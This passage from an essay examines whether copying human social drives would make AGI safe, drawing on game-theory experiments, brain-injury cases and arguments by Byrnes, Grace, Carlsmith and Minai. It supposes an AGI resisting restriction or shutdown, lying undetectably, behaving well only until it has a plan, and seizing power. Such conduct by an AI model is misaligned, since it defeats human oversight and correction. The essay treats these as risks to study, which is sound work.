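The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each received 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received nothing. For an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperation gives the higher combined score when λ is above (1 + p)/5, which is between 0.2 and 0.4. The agents' choices were partly random, so cooperation increased gradually as λ rose. When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at λ =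 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

Pairs of agents with no concern for each other (λ = 0) almost never cooperated, even when they learned to predict each other's behavior. With the same ability to predict and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

Concern also made the agents easy to exploit. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, and got 0 points per round while its partner got 5. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, but at λ = 0.6 the agent rated cooperation higher whatever it expected its partner to do. Only the caring agent was harmed in this experiment, but if people could exploit a caring AGI in the same way, they might also use it to harm others.

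Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could reduce its λ when its partner doesn't reciprocate, though they haven't tested the idea. Reducing λ might protect the agent, but it would be risky in an AGI, which might stop caring about people who tried to restrict it or shut it down.

They also let some agents plan further ahead. At λ = 0.3, planning two moves ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation from 47% to 95% against a partner that copied the agent's previous move, because defecting now would hurt the agent later. Against a partner like itself, which was much less responsive, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation. A very powerful AGI might have little to fear from people's reactions, which is one reason to ask whether its kindness would last.

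Both experiments illustrate the gap between knowing what others need and caring about it. This gap probably exists in any AGI that chooses actions by their scores. But the researchers put the partner's welfare directly into the score as a single number, so the experiments provide little evidence that engineers could do the same with human feelings, or that a simple drive would develop into anything like human compassion.

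### Hinton's maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the one familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically.

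The proposal is to copy one drive rather than a whole mind, so the AI could think and learn quite differently from a person. Byrnes sees no need for a separate drive to love humanity because he thinks love between companions works on much the same engineering principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Maternal care could conflict with agency. A good mother often overrules her baby, but she gradually stops as the child grows up. A superintelligent AI might always treat adults like babies and overrule them for their own good.

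## How exact the copy must be, and which human flaws it would carry

A designer who copies only a maternal instinct or a pair of social drives leaves out most of the human mind and will probably make mistakes in the part they copy. How much this matters depends on how "fragile" human values are, in two senses. Sensitivity of value formation is how much a mind's values change when its design or upbringing changes slightly. Fragility of value is the thesis that a small error in an AI's values could mean losing most of what people care about.

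How closely a rough copy of the human brain would match human values is a separate question from whether the match would be good enough. A rough copy might reliably acquire almost human values, and the small remaining difference might still be disastrous in a being that could reshape the world. It might also acquire noticeably different values that people could live with.

### Small changes in design

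Injuries in early childhood provide some evidence of how changes to the brain affect a person's values. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as infants. A vehicle had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumor from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes, with siblings who turned out well. They scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but both stole, lied frequently, assaulted people, failed to look after their own children and showed no remorse. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

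The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage happened in adulthood. Those patients made poor decisions and behaved inappropriately, but they still knew the moral rules and generally didn't steal or attack anyone. They had learned the rules before the injury, while the two younger patients may never have learned them. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes later research that found a similar pattern, in which damage earlier in life did less harm to general thinking and more to moral reasoning.

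Two cases are very few, and they don't show how many children with similar injuries grow up to behave well. According to *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, nobody can yet predict whether prefrontal damage will lead to crime. The damage was also substantial, so the cases are weak evidence about the effects of small errors in a copy. But they do suggest that a mind can lose much of its morality and keep most of its intelligence. If that is also true of AGIs, engineers couldn't conclude from good general performance that they had copied the parts that matter for morality.

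Subtler differences may matter too. In the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the neurologist Daniel Tranel says that the typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a CT or MRI scan. The cause of psychopathy might be genetic, environmental or both. A copy could therefore match every feature of the human brain visible on a scan and still lack something essential.

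No two people have the same brain or childhood, yet most come to dislike cruelty and want humanity to survive, so value formation must tolerate a good deal of ordinary variation. But evolution has had a long time to make human development cope with that variation. Engineers could make mistakes far outside the normal human range, and there is no reason to expect the copied design to cope with those.

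### Whom the AGI would care about

An AGI could have human-like sympathy but direct it at the wrong things. Byrnes worries that it might care as little about people as most people do about bacteria, or care so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people need.

He thinks the human brain has innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. They reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ on cases in between, such as flies. Experience can also change what the detectors respond to. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start caring about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

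Motivation also affects who gets sympathy. Sympathizing with someone in pain is unpleasant, so people sometimes stop caring about that person. An AGI would have the same incentive even if designers copied Sympathy Reward perfectly, and it might find it easier to stop regarding a suffering person as someone who matters than to relieve the suffering.

Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people, not animals. He expects the AGI to treat animals well because people want that, or mostly do, he says, when it requires no sacrifice from them. But treating animals well often does require sacrifice. The designers would be settling a moral disagreement by choosing what the detectors respond to, even if they thought the choice was technical.

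### Small changes in values

Even a fairly good copy might have values that are close to human ones but not the same. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that this could still ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored of doing the same thing. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so.

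Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being could lack boredom, useful as boredom may seem. He expects most goal-directed minds to explore only as much as they need to, and then spend most of their time on the best option they have found. On this view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of human evolution, so an AGI wouldn't acquire it just by becoming more intelligent.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace doubts that small errors would be so destructive. Yudkowsky's examples each leave out an entire value, which Grace compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces makes smaller mistakes, and what it produces usually looks like a face. An AI that learned human values from examples might likewise get every part roughly right. One reader commented that an AI searching for the highest score might find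 and exploit the flaws in what it had learned, as happens with images that fool a classifier.

Grace's distinction is a problem for some versions of human-like AGI. A complete copy of the human motivational system would presumably include boredom, and its errors would be of the milder kind. But a designer who installs only two social drives leaves out entire parts of human motivation, which is the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples. The AGI might pick up some of the missing values from people whose approval it wanted, but how many again depends on how its values form.

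Grace also points out that the world is already full of agents with slightly wrong values. Most individuals differ a little from broad human values, some differ a lot, and corporations and political processes have aims of their own. Laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its values faster than its influence grows. The outlook is much worse if an AI takes over suddenly, because its errors would be permanent. Grace thinks even that future might be wonderful, only short of the best possible.

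### People as a test of fragility

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. Two sets of values can agree closely about familiar choices because those choices shaped them both. An extremely powerful optimizer would consider a far wider range of possibilities, including many that no one has faced, and the two sets may disagree about those. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than one picked at random.

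Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, and he points out that nothing in it is specific to AI. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that very different moral systems all favor giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. But at the extreme, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Some of Carlsmith's friends don't object to endless repetition or to experience machines, and if Yudkowsky is right about fragility, they would ruin the future too.

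People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended adequately. He thinks a great many people, given that much power, would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, value is less fragile than the general argument implies, and a human-like AGI could differ from its designers about as much as they differ from one another without ruining everything.

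If the general argument is right after all, a more exact copy wouldn't help much, because even a perfect copy of an admirable person would have values slightly different from everyone else's. The sensible response would be to avoid giving any single mind, human or artificial, that much power.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about AI design in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He accepts for the sake of argument that an AI doing all it can to shape the distant future would need exactly the right values. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, somewhat as an honest person refuses to lie even when a lie would prevent several later ones. Such an AI could have quite strange motives, provided it behaved safely in the situations it actually met. Strange motives would still make its behavior harder to predict, and Carlsmith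 considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people.

This weakens both the case for human-like AGI and the case against it. If what matters is that an AGI refuses to seize power, developers may not need to copy most of human psychology, and the remaining benefit of human-likeness would be predictability.

### Flaws in a faithful copy

Some of Sotala and Yampolskiy's objections apply even to a good copy. An AGI that reasoned about ethics exactly as humans do might decide, as a few people have, that human extinction is desirable. Those people rarely persuade others and have no means of acting on their view, but an AGI might. A damaged file or a bad software update might also change an AGI as much as a small injury can change a person.

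The risk from rare flaws depends on whether the AGIs are copies of each other. Suppose 1% of human-like minds lacked concern for others (the number is invented). If 100 minds formed independently, the chance that at least one had this flaw would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The other minds would probably far outnumber any flawed ones and might be able to restrain them. If the 100 were copies of one mind, there would be a 99% chance that none had the flaw and a 1% chance that all did. Developers could learn about every copy by examining one thoroughly, but if they missed the flaw, there would be no unflawed copies to resist the flawed ones.

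Abuse of power is harder to treat as a rare flaw. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research in which people who felt powerful thought less of those with less power and saw them as objects to manipulate. Powerful people also tended to ignore social norms and to feel less distress and compassion when others suffered. An AGI might have far more power over people than people have over each other, so we can't infer from this research how large the effect would be. But it suggests that people's kindness to their equals is a poor guide to how a human-like AGI would treat people.

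Evolution gives a reason to expect this. Cooperating with those who cooperate and punishing those who don't works well between equals. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, it works even better to look cooperative but act selfishly whenever one can get away with it, and humans seem strongly disposed to do that. An AGI that no longer needed people could get away with a lot of selfish behavior.

### Honesty without the risk of being caught

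Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the motives he wants to copy would survive such an imbalance. He presents the two sides as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from how Byrnes stays honest. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which he can do because it might happen. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody had any realistic chance of discovering, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, approval helps people of similar power keep each other in line, but it would fail once one side was far stronger. The pessimist adds that people start to behave in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others.

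The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, though neither will expose them. The optimist also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes's own feelings also fit the pessimist's account less well than they first seemed to. He dislikes the thought of being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will openly disagree with people who will think less of him for it if he is confident he is right. He takes pride in being honest and correct, so he fears failing to be either.

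They also disagree about whether pride can last without some real contact with people who might find one out. The optimist suggests that if humans need such contact, engineers might be able to adjust the mechanism that creates the need. The pessimist suspects that the need has deeper causes.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. His evidence is thin, since it consists largely of one unusually scrupulous person's introspection, and Lee was a single ruler whose power had limits. The research on people who feel powerful supports the pessimist, at least about typical people. Byrnes could try to copy the exceptions instead, but he would have to know what makes them exceptional. Tests might not settle the matter either, because an AGI that merely feared getting caught would behave well until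 it had a plan it trusted.

### Editing out the flaws

Sotala and Yampolskiy think engineers could plausibly remove human flaws from a human-like AGI. Byrnes would probably leave out some human traits too, including teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. But each correction makes the AGI less like a human, so human experience becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do.

Status-seeking, for example, might be hard to edit out. Byrnes attributes it to Approval Reward, the same drive he hopes will produce honesty and respect for other people's wishes. Weakening that drive to make the AGI less vain might also make it less honest. Byrnes hopes to separate the two traits by controlling what the AGI learns to take pride in, which is more delicate than deleting a drive.

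The editing proposal therefore depends on small changes to the human design not producing very different values. Otherwise, deliberate corrections would be about as dangerous as mistakes, though engineers can at least choose their corrections and test them one at a time. Some parts of the design may tolerate changes while others don't, but the evidence from brain injuries is too coarse to show which.

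### Predictability and human-level reliability

Other defenders accept that the AGI will have flaws and rely, as Waser did, on people's familiarity with minds like their own. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that Jilk and colleagues argued along these lines in 2017 for neuromorphic AGI, whose architecture is inspired by the brain. They thought that knowing about human drives would also help developers plan the AGI's training.

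Critics reply that an inexact copy may have lost the safeguards of a real brain. Even an exact copy might behave worse than the original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Jilk and colleagues answer that proving anything about any AGI's behavior will probably be hard, so human-like designs shouldn't have to meet a standard that other designs can't meet either. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether other approaches will provide guarantees worth more than the trust people could place in a brain-like AGI. The argument from familiarity seems strongest where the AGI is in a human sort of situation, because what psychologists know about jealousy and ambition comes from studying people who couldn't copy themselves.

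In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes a lower standard, under which an AGI has bounded alignment if almost everyone it affects finds its behavior acceptable almost all the time. People expect no more than this from well-behaved humans and trained animals. Minai argues that they can't expect more from AGI, because the autonomy, creativity and ability to keep learning that it needs to be useful would also allow it to deceive and disobey.

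Minai thinks more natural designs would make bounded alignment easier, because people and AGIs could understand each other better. The AGI should also learn values in stages from the beginning, as children do. Minai compares the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting its behavior afterward to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. Even deeply learned values might fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in humans.

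Behaving acceptably "almost always" is a reasonable standard for a person, because people make a limited number of decisions and others can usually stop them. An AGI that made a million decisions a day and behaved acceptably in 99.99% of them would behave unacceptably 100 times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, but Minai's definition sets no limit on how bad the worst could be. Minai concedes that if AGIs become much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to restrain them than chimpanzees are to restrain us.

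### Competition from less human designs

Even a safe human-like AGI might lose out to less human designs, which might not be safe. One reason is that a brain-like system is difficult to upgrade. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that most developers will want an AGI with large advantages over people, and that a very non-human architecture may be the best way to get some of those advantages.

So far, the most successful AI systems have not followed the human model. Minai describes language models as statistical rather than biological in design, though he expects AI to take on more features of living things as it becomes more general. If he is right, competition could favor brain-like learning and thinking, but not necessarily human-like kindness, because an AGI without sympathy could take profitable opportunities that a sympathetic one would refuse.
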